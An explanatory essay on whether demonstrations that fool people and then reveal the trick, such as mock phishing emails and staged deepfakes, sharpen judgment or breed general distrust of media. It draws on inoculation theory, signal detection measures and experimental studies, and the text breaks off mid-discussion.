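# Do demonstrations that fool people and then reveal the trick teach good judgment or general distrust of media?

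## What the demonstrations are and how to tell better judgment from general doubt

A deceive-then-reveal demonstration fools people on purpose and then tells them so, in order to teach them something. In a common workplace example, a company's security team sends staff an email that imitates a parcel service and asks them to log in. Anyone who types a password lands on a page explaining that the security team wrote the email. The email is the deception, and the page is the reveal. The lesson is what the organisers want staff to learn, usually a habit such as checking the sender's address before clicking.

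Teachers, journalists and campaigners use the same design with other material. Some show an audience a deepfake (video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to seem authentic) and then reveal that it is fake. Others stage a hoax, set a quiz that mixes photographs with AI-generated pictures, or teach a class a plausible falsehood and admit it before the lesson ends.

The organisers hope that people who have fallen for one fake will examine the next more carefully and get better at telling fake from real. Critics fear that people will learn a cruder lesson, that nothing on a screen deserves belief. Someone who learns that will dismiss genuine recordings too, which helps a politician who wants to disown one. Scholars call the benefit of falsely calling real evidence fake the liar's dividend, though how often anyone benefits this way is a separate question.

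If a demonstration teaches either good judgment or general distrust, people who have gone through it will call more fakes fake. The two effects differ in how people judge genuine material, so a study that leaves out genuine material cannot show which one occurred.

### Why fooling people might teach them anything

The hope that these demonstrations teach good judgment draws heavily on inoculation theory. Around 1960 the psychologist William McGuire was studying beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He reasoned that someone who has never heard an argument against such a belief is confident in it but unprepared to defend it, like a person raised in a germ-free environment. Hearing a little of the opposing argument, together with a rebuttal, should then work like a vaccine made from a weakened virus.

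McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 psychology students, who rated their agreement with four health beliefs on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.44 without any messages and 9.94 after a 600-word attack on the belief. Among students who had first read a refutation of the same arguments, it was 12.16. But when the attack used arguments that the refutation had not covered, the average was 9.96, about the same as with no refutation. Students did better against unfamiliar arguments (11.25) when McGuire had also given them positive reasons for holding the belief. Earlier experiments had found some carry-over from refutation alone, so the 1961 results are not conclusive, but they suggest that a defence against one attack may not protect against another.

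Researchers now apply the idea to misinformation, calling it inoculation or prebunking. They warn people about manipulation and show them a weakened example before they meet the real thing. Researchers disagree about whether the warning is essential, and *Testing Mechanisms and Effects of Inoculation* (2022) describes it as usual but not required. They also disagree about whether the modern versions sharpen judgment or only spread doubt.

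A deceive-then-reveal demonstration fits the medical analogy loosely. McGuire's inoculated students met counterarguments already labelled as misguided, whereas a person who falls for a staged deepfake gets the full-strength version first and the treatment afterwards. McGuire also tested putting the attack before the refutation, which he called restoration. It worked about as well as the vaccine order when the refutation answered the same arguments the attack used (12.31), and failed about as badly when it did not (9.62). So there is decent reason to think that a good reveal can undo the particular falsehood it exposes. The organisers usually want to teach a habit that carries over to fakes they never showed, which is harder.

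The study also ended with a reveal. McGuire had told the students that they were helping to develop a test of "analytic thinking ability" for selecting government staff, then explained the deceptions and stressed that the messages were propaganda. The students rated their beliefs before that explanation, so the ratings cannot be used to measure the reveal's effect.

The theoretical background to this fear is the idea of a truth default. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that normally doubting does not even occur to them. Levine considers this sensible because communication would break down if everybody had to verify everything, and because most people are honest most of the time, so believing is usually correct. The drawback is that people occasionally believe a liar.

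On this account, a reveal is a strong trigger for suspicion. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats public warnings about generative AI as something that can push people out of their default of belief. The theory doesn't specify what people will then suspect, and Levine's own evidence gives little reason to expect them to suspect the right things. *When to believe lies* reports that people averaged 54% correct across hundreds of experiments in which they sorted truths from lies, where guessing gives 50%. The same experiments also offer some evidence that a single trick will not destroy trust, because participants still believed more often than they doubted even after an explicit warning that some of the speakers might be lying.

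### Hits, false alarms and the threshold between them

To find out whether people suspect fakes in particular or media in general, researchers use signal detection theory, a method from the 1950s for analysing decisions based on unclear evidence. Suppose somebody has to decide whether a video is fake. Whatever they notice, such as an odd shadow, an unlikely claim or an unfamiliar account, adds up to some amount of evidence that it is fake. Fakes produce more of this evidence on average, but they overlap with genuine videos, since some genuine videos look strange and some fakes look flawless. The person therefore needs a threshold, and calls a video fake when the evidence exceeds it.

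How well the person does then depends on two separate things. The first is how far apart the fakes and the genuine items lie on that scale of evidence, which depends on the person's skill and how good the fakes are. The second is where the person sets the threshold. Moving it in either direction reduces one kind of error but increases the other. As Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, shifting the threshold to miss fewer targets means accepting more false alarms.

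Researchers estimate both facts from two percentages. The hit rate is the share of fakes that a person calls fake. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the same person wrongly calls fake. The function z turns each percentage into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

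c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The measure d′ ("d prime") shows discrimination, how well a person separates fakes from genuine items. A d′ of zero means they are guessing. The criterion, c, measures response bias, their general readiness to call items fake, separately from that skill. It is zero when they mistake fakes for genuine items at the same rate as genuine items for fakes, negative when they lean towards "fake" and positive when they lean towards "genuine". Someone who calls 84% of fakes and 16% of genuine items fake has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

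Some researchers treat true news as the signal. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, for instance, a false alarm means believing a false story, the opposite of its meaning here. Swapping the labels leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c can mean more doubt in one article and less in another. Stating such results in words, for example that people became more willing to call things false, is safer.

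The theory also explains why lower reliability ratings for fakes after a demonstration prove so little. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw this one" every time. The participant gets a perfect score, but so would a person with no memory who said yes to every face. Wixted calls the mistake of testing only one kind of item surprisingly common. A study makes the same mistake if it shows people a deepfake, reveals it, then shows them only more deepfakes and reports that they believed fewer of them. People who had stopped believing videos in general would produce the same result.

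Including genuine items helps, but the scoring method still matters. Wixted compares two imaginary participants who score 84% and 74% correct on a face-memory test. The one who scores 74% says "old" to 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, meaning that they remember equally well and differ only in how readily they say "old".

Many misinformation studies report discernment, the average accuracy rating of true items minus the average for false ones. This measure can also change when only a person's threshold for calling items fake shifts. Someone who calls 20% of fakes and 2.6% of genuine items fake has a d′ of 1.1. If they became much more suspicious without gaining skill, they might call 71% of fakes and 29% of genuine items fake. Their d′ would still be 1.1, but the gap between the two percentages would grow from about 17 points to 42.

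### Two demonstrations that look alike on fakes

A hypothetical person calls 60% of fakes and 20% of genuine items fake. They go through either demonstration A or demonstration B, then scroll through a feed of 1,000 items, 50 of them fake.

| | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | d′ | c | Fakes caught (of 50) | Genuine items doubted (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.29 | 30 | 190 |
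| After A | 75% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.08 | 37 or 38 | 190 |
| After B | 75% | 34% | 1.1 | −0.13 | 37 or 38 | 323 |

A test that used only fakes would show the same improvement for A and B, from 60% to 75%. But the person gets better at telling fakes from genuine items only after A. B lowers their threshold for doubting an item, so they catch seven or eight more fakes but also doubt about 130 more genuine items.

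B produces blanket distrust, in which a person doubts both genuine and fake items more but gets no better at telling them apart. Most organisers would aim for calibrated skepticism, which means doubting fakes much more than genuine items, at a level that fits how common fakes are. A is only a step towards this, because even after A, about five in six of the items that the person calls fake are genuine.

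The value in the c column also falls after A, even though the person doubts no more genuine items than before. This is because c measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint moves when fakes become easier to spot. A lower c is therefore weak evidence of blanket distrust unless the false alarm rate has also risen.

### How much doubt is the right amount

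It would be wrong to conclude that any rise in false alarms counts against a demonstration. A person who believes everything has no false alarms and catches nothing. The best threshold depends on how common fakes are and on what each kind of error costs, and Landy, in a handbook chapter also titled *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the rule. In the terms used here, a person should call an item fake when

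(how much likelier this evidence is from a fake than from a genuine item) > (genuine items ÷ fakes) × (cost of doubting a genuine item ÷ cost of believing a fake)

Landy's full version also counts the benefits of right answers, but the logic is the same. If 5% of items are fake and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the right-hand side is 95 ÷ 5, or 19, so the evidence should favour "fake" by 19 to 1 before a person calls an item fake. With weaker evidence, the item is still more likely to be genuine, because genuine items are so much more common.

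This is a much stricter standard than the person in the table applies. With their skill (a d′ of 1.1), the ideal threshold is so high that they would label as fake fewer than 2 in 100 fakes and almost no genuine items. They would make about 50 mistakes in the 1,000 items, nearly all of them fakes they believed, compared with 210 before either demonstration. Someone who believed the whole feed would also make 50, so a person with that little skill gains almost nothing by doubting if both kinds of mistake count equally.

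The two kinds of error are seldom equally harmful. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener, for whom a false alarm means an irritated passenger and a miss may mean a bomb on the plane. The rarity of bombs is a reason to set a high threshold for raising an alarm, and the harm from a miss is a reason to set a low one. B produces about 133 extra false alarms for 7.5 extra catches, so it is worth having only if believing a fake is more than about 18 times as harmful as doubting something genuine. That could easily be true for a finance clerk who gets a phone call in the boss's voice asking for an urgent transfer, since ringing back takes a minute and not doing so could lose the company a fortune. It is hard to see a ratio that high for somebody reading the day's headlines.

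Much depends on the 5% figure, which comes from *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022). The paper collected estimates of the share of misinformation in people's online news, which ran from 0.7% to 6% in the United States and were about 1% in Germany and 0.1% in Britain. Nearly all the underlying studies counted news from unreliable outlets and left out private posts, group chats and memes. They also cover rich countries and predate the wide use of AI image and video generators. So 5% is a reasonable guess for news but a poor one for, say, a stranger's video forwarded in a family chat. If half the items in a feed were fake, B would catch 75 more fakes and raise 70 more false alarms, which many people would accept.

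Acerbi and colleagues used their estimate to argue that researchers worry too much about gullibility. In their simulation, people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, and the quality of their beliefs is scored as the share of reliable items accepted minus the share of false ones. They report that eliminating belief in misinformation improved this score as much as raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61%. Simple averages from their assumptions put the equivalent rise closer to 1.6 points than 1, which hardly changes the argument. A more important limitation is that the score counts every item equally, so a very damaging falsehood weighs no more than a trivial one. Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that accounting for it would change the result.

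Another reason to expect demonstrations to push people towards doubt is that everything in a typical one is fake. Participants learn nothing about how rare fakes are, and the reveal corrects them only for believing a fake, never for dismissing a real clip. Feedback means telling people after each judgment whether they were right, on genuine items as well as fakes, so they also learn when their doubt was unwarranted. Even with feedback, people may become too suspicious, because laboratory tests typically contain as many fakes as genuine items. A threshold for calling an item fake that suits such a test is far too low for a feed with 5% fakes. Landy notes that people are bad at choosing the best threshold when one kind of item is much rarer than the other.

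### Where people start from

Whether extra doubt helps also depends on how much doubt people already have, and the truth default is a poor guide to that for news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 comparisons, and the average difference was large, at 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d, which is not the same as d′). Their errors leaned towards doubt, as they were somewhat worse at accepting true stories than at rejecting false ones, by a small margin of 0.32 standard deviations.

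The paper shows why the two findings have to stay separate. In a hypothetical example, participants in one study accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, while those in another accept 80% and 50%. The gap is 30 points in both, but the first group's larger error is rejecting true news and the second group's is believing false news. A demonstration that raised suspicion a little might help the second group, but it would make the first group reject even more true news.

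People varied a good deal around the average. Among the 42,074 participants whose individual answers Pfänder and Altay could analyse, 59% leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief. Participants told true stories from false ones about equally well whichever political side a story favoured, but they were much more doubtful of stories that went against their own side. They showed no clear lean towards doubt or belief when a story favoured their side.

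Several things may explain why news differs from the lie-detection experiments, where people lean towards belief. Those experiments mostly concern one person talking to another, and trust in news is low in much of the world. Headlines with pictures, as they appear on social media, also drew more doubt than plain text did. The survey setting probably plays a part too, because asking people to rate a headline's accuracy already triggers suspicion. People scrolling at home may be more trusting, and less careful, than in a survey.

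The largest reservation about the lean towards doubt is how researchers chose the stories. Most studies took their false items from fact-checking sites, which tend to cover claims that have already attracted notice. For three papers, researchers instead collected headlines as outlets published them and had participants and checkers rate them shortly afterwards. The 10,170 American participants in those papers were worse at telling true from false than people in most studies, and they erred towards believing too much. Pfänder and Altay say the lean towards doubt probably depends on which false news is selected. I would not want a demonstration's designer to treat it as universal, but on present evidence it is the better starting assumption for news that people are asked to judge.

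## Volunteers shown that they had been fooled

Long before deepfakes existed, psychologists tested whether showing people that they had been fooled improves their judgment or makes them distrustful. One team showed people that an advertisement had just fooled them, then measured how they responded to other advertisements, including honest ones. Other researchers studied volunteers who had been misled in an experiment and then debriefed, meaning that the experimenter explained the deception at the end, to see whether they became suspicious of later experiments.

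### Advertisements with false experts

An advertisement for a heart drug may feature a cardiologist or an actor in a white coat. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) ran three studies on teaching people to tell the two apart. In the first, participants learned that an appeal to authority is legitimate when the person shown is a real expert on the product, and illegitimate when the person only looks like one. Compared with people who had not had the lesson, they were then less persuaded by advertisements with false authorities and more persuaded by advertisements with legitimate ones. General distrust can't easily explain this, since it would have made both kinds less persuasive.

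In the second study, the resistance carried over to advertisements the participants had not seen in the lesson, lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory. Evidence that McGuire's refutations carry over in this way is mixed. He rebutted particular health claims, whereas Sagarin and colleagues taught a rule that applies to any advertisement with an expert in it.

The third study dealt with what the researchers call the illusion of invulnerability. People readily agree that advertisers manipulate the public, but they tend to think that it happens to others, so they can accept a warning without applying it to themselves. The researchers therefore compared telling participants that they were vulnerable with proving it to them. To prove it, they had participants judge a deceptive advertisement, then look back at their own answers and read that if they had found it even somewhat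 convincing, it had fooled them. This produced the strongest resistance to deceptive advertisements. Sagarin and colleagues concluded that people resist when they see that a message is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that the manipulation could work on them personally.

This is probably the best experimental argument for fooling people on purpose, because it shows something deception can do that a lecture cannot. The illusion also seems to extend to misinformation. *Inoculation hesitancy* (2024), a set of studies on why people might decline training against misinformation, found that participants rated their own ability to detect it well above the average person's and thought they came across it less often than others did. Many saw little need for the training, and a demonstration that fools them would at least challenge that belief.

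In the first study, legitimate advertisements became more persuasive after a lesson, and nobody was shown that they had been fooled. The result is therefore good evidence that teaching people what to look for need not make them cynical, but weaker evidence that the reveal is equally harmless. The follow-up work includes a 2007 study by Savia Coutinho and Sagarin, one of the original researchers, and there appears to be no independent direct replication.

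The experiments also tested something different from spotting fake media. The researchers sorted the advertisements by the same rule they had taught, which readers could apply by looking at the page and asking whether the person was an expert on the product. A deepfake of a real cardiologist would pass that test. The experiments measured how persuasive people found an advertisement, not whether they could tell it was fake. If anything carries over to media, it is that people who have seen themselves fooled take the lesson more seriously. They would still need a rule that works, and a good deepfake may have nothing in the picture that a rule could detect.

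In the hesitancy studies, people were reluctant to take training from sources they did not trust. This may be another difficulty for deceive-then-reveal demonstrations, because whoever runs one has just admitted to misleading the audience.

### Why economists ban deception and psychologists allow it

Experimental economists have worried about that admission for decades. They pay volunteers to play games with real money, and the results mean little if the volunteers doubt the rules. Someone who suspects that the "other player" is a computer, or that the payment will never come, may play differently. Researchers also share a pool of volunteers, so one researcher's lie can make other researchers' subjects suspicious. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002), in *The Costs of Deception*, describe the volunteers' expectation of honesty as a common good that each deception may deplete. They argue that psychologists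 have used deception far more often than their own ethical guidelines intend because the researcher who deceives bears only part of the harm.

Economics journals do not publish experiments that use deception, and according to Collins (2025), in *The AI that wasn't*, some reject them without review. However, *What is considered deception in experimental economics* notes that authors and reviewers can disagree about whether leaving out relevant information or using misleading wording counts as deception.

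Psychologists reply that some behaviour disappears when people know what the experimenter is looking for, so obedience, for example, could not have been studied openly. They add that volunteers seldom seem to mind. A 1988 review by Larry Christensen concluded that people found deception experiments more enjoyable and more beneficial than honest ones. Ortmann and Hertwig answer that a volunteer can enjoy a trick and still be suspicious next time. They also point out that in one survey Christensen relied on, 20% of the students said that an experiment had left them feeling very nervous, humiliated, wrongly deceived or something similar.

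A campaign group that fools an audience with a staged video gets the attention, but if the audience trusts video less afterwards, some of the harm falls on honest broadcasters. Economists and psychologists face much the same problem when they deceive volunteers, and they have gathered a fair amount of evidence on whether such harm occurs.

### What the reveal does to suspicion

In 1998, Nicholas Epley and Chuck Huff published the most useful experiment on this question. Their volunteers did a reading comprehension task and received made-up feedback on their performance. Half then got a full explanation that revealed the deception, and the other half got a partial one that left it out. Both groups had been deceived in the same way, so any difference between them came from the reveal.

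The volunteers who learned of the deception expected to be more suspicious of what experimenters told them in future, and the difference was still there three months later. Otherwise they reported little harm from being deceived, and negative feedback upset people more than the deception did. Ortmann and Hertwig stress the awkward implication that the debriefing required by ethical rules is itself what makes people suspicious.

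Volunteers also rated the statement "psychologists are trustworthy and honest". Judging by their answers, they had become wary of being in an experiment, but not of psychologists in general.

This suspicion may be closer to good judgment than to blanket distrust. Epley and Huff counted the articles published in 1996 in the leading journal of social psychology and found that 42% used deception, so a volunteer who expects to be misled in such a laboratory has a fairly accurate idea of the odds. Falsehoods are much rarer in news, where the same level of suspicion would mostly fall on genuine items. It could therefore do harm if people carried it outside the laboratory, but Epley and Huff did not test whether anyone did.

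In a 1994 survey, Edward Krupat and Robert Garonzik asked 255 psychology students what they would expect if they took part in a study. Here too, a single past encounter with deception was enough to make students expect more of it, while the number of psychology courses they had taken made no significant difference. Unlike Epley and Huff, Krupat and Garonzik did not randomly assign students to be deceived, so other differences between the students could have contributed.

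### Whether suspicious people act differently

Suspicion may not change how a person behaves. The older evidence that it does comes mostly from conformity experiments, in which actors give a wrong answer and the researcher watches whether the volunteer goes along. Ortmann and Hertwig found 14 studies that compared suspicious with unsuspicious volunteers. The suspicious volunteers conformed less in ten of them, and there was no significant difference in the other four.

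These studies usually asked about suspicion afterwards, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Someone who resisted the group may find it easy to say later that they had seen through the trick. Other volunteers hide what they know. In a pair of experiments from 1973, an accomplice told volunteers about the study in advance, and roughly 30% to 80% of them, depending on the condition, later denied having heard anything. The *APS Observer*, the magazine of the Association for Psychological Science, quotes researchers who complain that their field measures suspicion superficially or ignores it.

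Experiments that created suspicion on purpose avoid some of this. Volunteers behaved differently when they learned in detail what a study was really about, or were told that the experimenter would definitely deceive them. When they were told only that deception might occur, they mostly did not. That looks like the advertising result, in which a general caution did less than a specific demonstration. But one of the researchers proposed a more mundane explanation at the time. Volunteers may already assume that psychologists might deceive them, in which case they would have learned nothing new from the vague warning.

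Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested the economists' fear in *To deceive or not to deceive* by deceiving some volunteers and watching how they behaved in honest experiments weeks later. At the University of California, Berkeley, 261 volunteers, mostly students, played a game in which one player can send money to another. The money triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to send back. About half the volunteers played with each other. The rest thought they did, but played against a computer programmed to imitate earlier human players. The researchers told the deceived volunteers the truth while those volunteers waited for their cheques.

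Two to three weeks later, everyone received an invitation to another study, apparently from an unrelated researcher. Those who came back played three standard games. They divided $20 between themselves and a stranger, made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and chose whether to cooperate with a partner or defect (pursue their own gain at the partner's expense). Jamison and colleagues expected deceived volunteers to suspect that the partner was a computer again, and so to keep more money and cooperate less.

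| | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Came back for the second study | 58% | 51% |
| Women who came back | 66% | 43% |
| Men who came back | 48% | 65% |
| Average amount kept out of $20 | $14.58 | $14.92 |
| Defected against their partner | 65% | 68% |
| Made contradictory lottery choices | 3% | 14% |

Contrary to the main prediction, the two groups treated their partners almost identically. The clearest effect was that deceived women were much less likely to return, and this result remained significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Deceived men were more likely to return, but that result was weaker and was not significant after the correction. In the lotteries, deceived volunteers more often switched inconsistently between the options. Jamison and colleagues suggest that they no longer took the task seriously. But the numbers are small, at nine of 65 deceived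 volunteers against two of 77 others, and since only 55% of the original volunteers returned, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

When Jamison and colleagues showed the results to economists and psychologists, each group thought the data supported its own view. Later work has mostly supported the psychologists' view. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, report a replication that lost only 8% of its volunteers between the two stages and found no differences in behaviour. Barrera and Simpson (2012), in *Much Ado About Deception*, tested direct and indirect exposure to deception in separate experiments and concluded that neither significantly affected the validity of results.

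Rahwan and colleagues also ran two experiments with more than 2,000 people recruited online. Participants flipped a coin or rolled a die in private and reported the outcome for money, so they could lie. To provoke suspicion, the researchers told one group that the study was about "Juggling Clowns". That group became more suspicious, but it was no more or less honest. Participants who said that researchers had deceived them in the past were also more suspicious in general, and no less honest. They were 13 percentage points more likely to remember correctly what the study was supposed to be about. Being deceived may have taught them to read more carefully, but people who read carefully may also be better at noticing and remembering deceptions.

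Max Krasnow, Rhea Howard and Adar Eisenbruch (2019) came closest to measuring false alarms. They had more than 600 people play similar games and then asked them about suspicion. They deceived nobody, so any suspicion participants voiced was mistaken. The Psychonomic Society's summary of the research, *To deceive or not to deceive*, reports that people who had been deceived in the past were no more likely to be suspicious than people who hadn't. Suspicious participants also played much like trusting ones. These results conflict with the findings of Epley and Huff and of Rahwan and colleagues. One possible reason is that Epley and Huff asked people how suspicious they expected to be, and people may predict more wariness than they show during an ordinary task.

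### How far suspicion travels

The advertising studies and the deception studies can look contradictory because they measure different things. Sagarin and colleagues looked at how people judged the next message, and found that they became choosier. The deception researchers looked for signs of lost trust, mostly in how people treated the next experimenter, who belongs to the same profession as the one who lied to them. A demonstration could easily do well on the first measure and badly on the second, for instance if viewers got better at spotting fake clips but stopped believing the organisation that had shown them one.

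The laboratory findings on trust are fairly reassuring for organisers. In *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, misleading instructions and false feedback did not reduce volunteers' trust in psychological researchers, but unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter was harmful. If that holds outside the laboratory, a courteous and competent reveal should do little damage to trust in the organiser.

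These experiments are less useful as evidence about media, because none of them tested how deceived volunteers judged a photograph, a recording or a news report afterwards. Volunteers in a laboratory also know who deceived them and can avoid that person's experiments in future, as many of the women at Berkeley did. A viewer who learns that a convincing video was fake has no such obvious person to distrust, because the next video could come from anyone. Several older studies found that being deceived affected volunteers' later behaviour more when the new experiment resembled the old one. If the same is true of media, an exposed deepfake might affect how people see other videos much more than how they see newspaper articles.

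In a disturbing case reported by Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr in 1987, a volunteer had a genuine epileptic seizure during an experiment. Three of the five other participants, all introductory psychology students, said afterwards that they had questioned whether it was real and believed that the experimenter and the victim were staging it. The most suspicious student had begun studying psychology at school, and another remembered reading about the obedience experiments. This is a single incident with five witnesses, and the students' suspicion seems to have come mainly from coursework. Cook, Calder and colleagues (1970), in *Demand Characteristics and Three Conceptions of the Frequently Deceived Subject*, found that knowing about deception and experiencing it have different effects, so the case is an uncertain guide to the effects of revealing a trick. But the students made the mistake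 that critics of demonstrations fear, doubting a person who needed help because they knew that such scenes were often staged.

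## A deepfake exposed to its viewers, compared with warnings that fool nobody

None of the volunteers in those laboratories went on to judge a news clip. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) ran an experiment much closer to the demonstrations that journalists and campaigners put on. They showed a group of Germans a deepfake, told them it was fake, and measured what they then thought of recorded media.

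### What 951 Germans thought after the reveal

Each of the 951 participants got a news item as audio, ordinary video or 360° video, which lets the viewer look around in every direction. Within each format, some people got a deepfake and others got authentic news. The researchers asked their questions before and after the reveal, so they could compare each person's two sets of answers. The group with authentic news showed how much answers change when there is no deception to learn about.

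The questions covered how credible people find audio-visual media in general and how confident they are that they can tell real media from fake (self-efficacy). In all three formats, credibility fell after people learned that the item was fake. It held steady in the group given authentic news, so the reveal probably caused the fall. Self-efficacy changed even among people who were given only authentic news. Perhaps questions about spotting fakes are enough to make people reconsider how well they would do. If so, an organiser can affect an audience's confidence without fooling anybody.

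Critics of demonstrations could fairly cite the fall in credibility. In *Beyond the known*, a short account on the ViDSS Blog of the doctoral research behind the experiment, Weikmann writes that participants "doubted the truthfulness of these media forms". But ratings of media in general would probably fall after a good demonstration as well as a bad one, because people who have just learned to recognise fakes they used to miss also have reason to trust recordings a little less. Both outcomes were opinions, and neither tests how accurately participants judge new clips.

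Participants were also not measured again later, so the fall may have lasted hours or months. Weikmann writes in the blog post that seeing is no longer believing "to a certain degree" and that the claim needs much more testing. The study does not appear to have been replicated so far.

It is hard to say how much less people should have trusted media afterward. One staged example is poor evidence of how common deepfakes are, so someone who trusts all recorded media less because of it is probably overreacting, at least about mainstream news.

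Weikmann and colleagues conclude that the format mattered little. I would put less weight on this than on the main result. The experiment's preregistration, *On being fooled* (Greber, Weikmann and Nikolaou, 2022), gave a planned sample of 1,080 participants, and the final sample was about 12% smaller. With participants split into six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between audio and video. The question was also about audio-visual media, so it doesn't show whether the doubt extends to written news. In a 2026 online experiment with fake celebrity stories, people's difficulty checking one item carried over to later fakes only within the same medium, from text to text or from video to video. That fits the older deception research, in which suspicion carried over most when the new situation resembled the old one.

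### The Obama video without its reveal

An organiser can't guarantee that the reveal will stay attached to the deception. In April 2018 a video spread on WhatsApp in India that seemed to show two men on a motorbike snatching a small child from a street. It came from a Pakistani public education film about child abduction. Somebody had cut the ending, in which one of the actors gets off the motorbike and holds up a sign asking viewers to look after their children. The panic led to eight weeks of mob violence in which at least nine innocent people died.

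In the same month, BuzzFeed published a deepfake of Barack Obama as a public warning. For the first 35 seconds, Obama appears to speak from the Oval Office and call Donald Trump a crude name. Then the screen splits to show the comedian Jordan Peele, who supplied the voice and facial movements.

Two political communication researchers used this video in 2020 to test the effect of the reveal. They randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to watch a four-second clip containing only the insult, a 26-second clip that also stopped before the reveal, or the whole video. The 26-second clip began with a hint, when the fake Obama says that "our enemies" can now make anyone appear to say anything. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

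| What people watched | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, no reveal | 14.9% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 16.4% | 46.7% | 36.9% |
| Whole video with reveal | 16.9% | 55.6% | 27.5% |

The reveal did not reduce outright belief. About one in six people who had watched Peele doing the impersonation still answered yes, although the word "ever" may have led some of them to think about what Obama says in private. Similarly, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), most participants relied on a deepfake's content even after an explicit warning that it was fake.

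The reveal did reduce uncertainty, by eight or nine percentage points. People who answered "don't know" also trusted news on social media less, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier trust in it. The researchers concluded that a deepfake shown without its reveal lowers trust by leaving people unsure.

The effect behind that conclusion is very small. Watching a cut version made people 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, and unsure people scored 0.175 points lower on a trust question with four possible answers. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.015 points. The estimated effect of the cut versions on trust through all other routes was 0.005 points in the opposite direction, with a standard error of 0.034. Overall, people who saw the reveal and people who didn't trusted social media news about equally. The researchers could not randomly assign uncertainty, so something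 else about the unsure people may explain their lower trust.

The bigger limitation for anyone planning a demonstration is that every participant watched some version of the deepfake. The experiment can therefore show that a reveal is better than leaving people in doubt, but not that people end up more trusting or better informed than if they had never seen the deepfake. Weikmann and colleagues included a comparison group that saw only authentic news, and the people who learned of a fake came out less trusting. The two results are compatible, because a reveal may repair only part of the damage that the deception does.

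### Warnings without a trick

People who become more doubtful after a reveal may be reacting to learning that convincing fakes exist, rather than to being fooled. An organiser could tell them this in a sentence, and several experiments have tested the effect of giving only that warning.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two experiments on deepfake warnings in the United States in 2020. In one, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording, and the rest saw a deepfake of the same speech in which software had replaced the actor's face. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say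 things they never said.

Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to +3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 for the real video. A useful warning would have raised it more for the deepfake, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Among people who saw the deepfake, the share who agreed that it was one rose from 24.2% to 35.4%. Part of the change was uncertainty, as the share who neither agreed nor disagreed also rose, from 32.1% to 38.9%.

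The other experiment used a real clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Ternovski and colleagues chose it because the position is unusual for a Republican and few people knew that Romney had held it. They analysed the answers of 1,925 people who knew Romney's party. With the warning, 34.6% wrongly agreed that the clip was a deepfake, against 24.2% without it. The warning also lowered by 14.1 percentage points the share who accepted that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion. Such warnings could therefore help politicians disown real recordings.

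These results are striking, but the set-up made better judgment almost impossible. The real and fake versions of the essential-oils speech showed the same man saying the same words, and people could not tell them apart even without the warning. When viewers have nothing to notice, a warning can only change how readily they call a video fake. The warning also sat directly above the clip, so viewers may reasonably have taken it as a comment on that video. Ternovski and colleagues point out that in ordinary life much more time may pass between hearing about deepfakes and watching a politician, and they caution against applying the result to every kind of information about deepfakes.

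Tulin and colleagues used different material for the warning and for the test that followed. In November 2023 they assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story, with a realistic picture, about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another watched a video of similar length on using the same tools to make art, with a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes as the example. The control group watched no video. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

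The group that had watched the video about fake news called more items false than the control group did. Their odds of calling an item false were 16% higher, which is about four percentage points when people call roughly half of the items false. The increase was about the same for genuine and fake items. The video made no difference to how well people told fake items from genuine ones, with a d′ of 0.12 in the control group and 0.14 among those who had watched it. Both figures are close to guessing, since a person who calls 53% of fake items and 47% of genuine items false has a d′ of 0.15.

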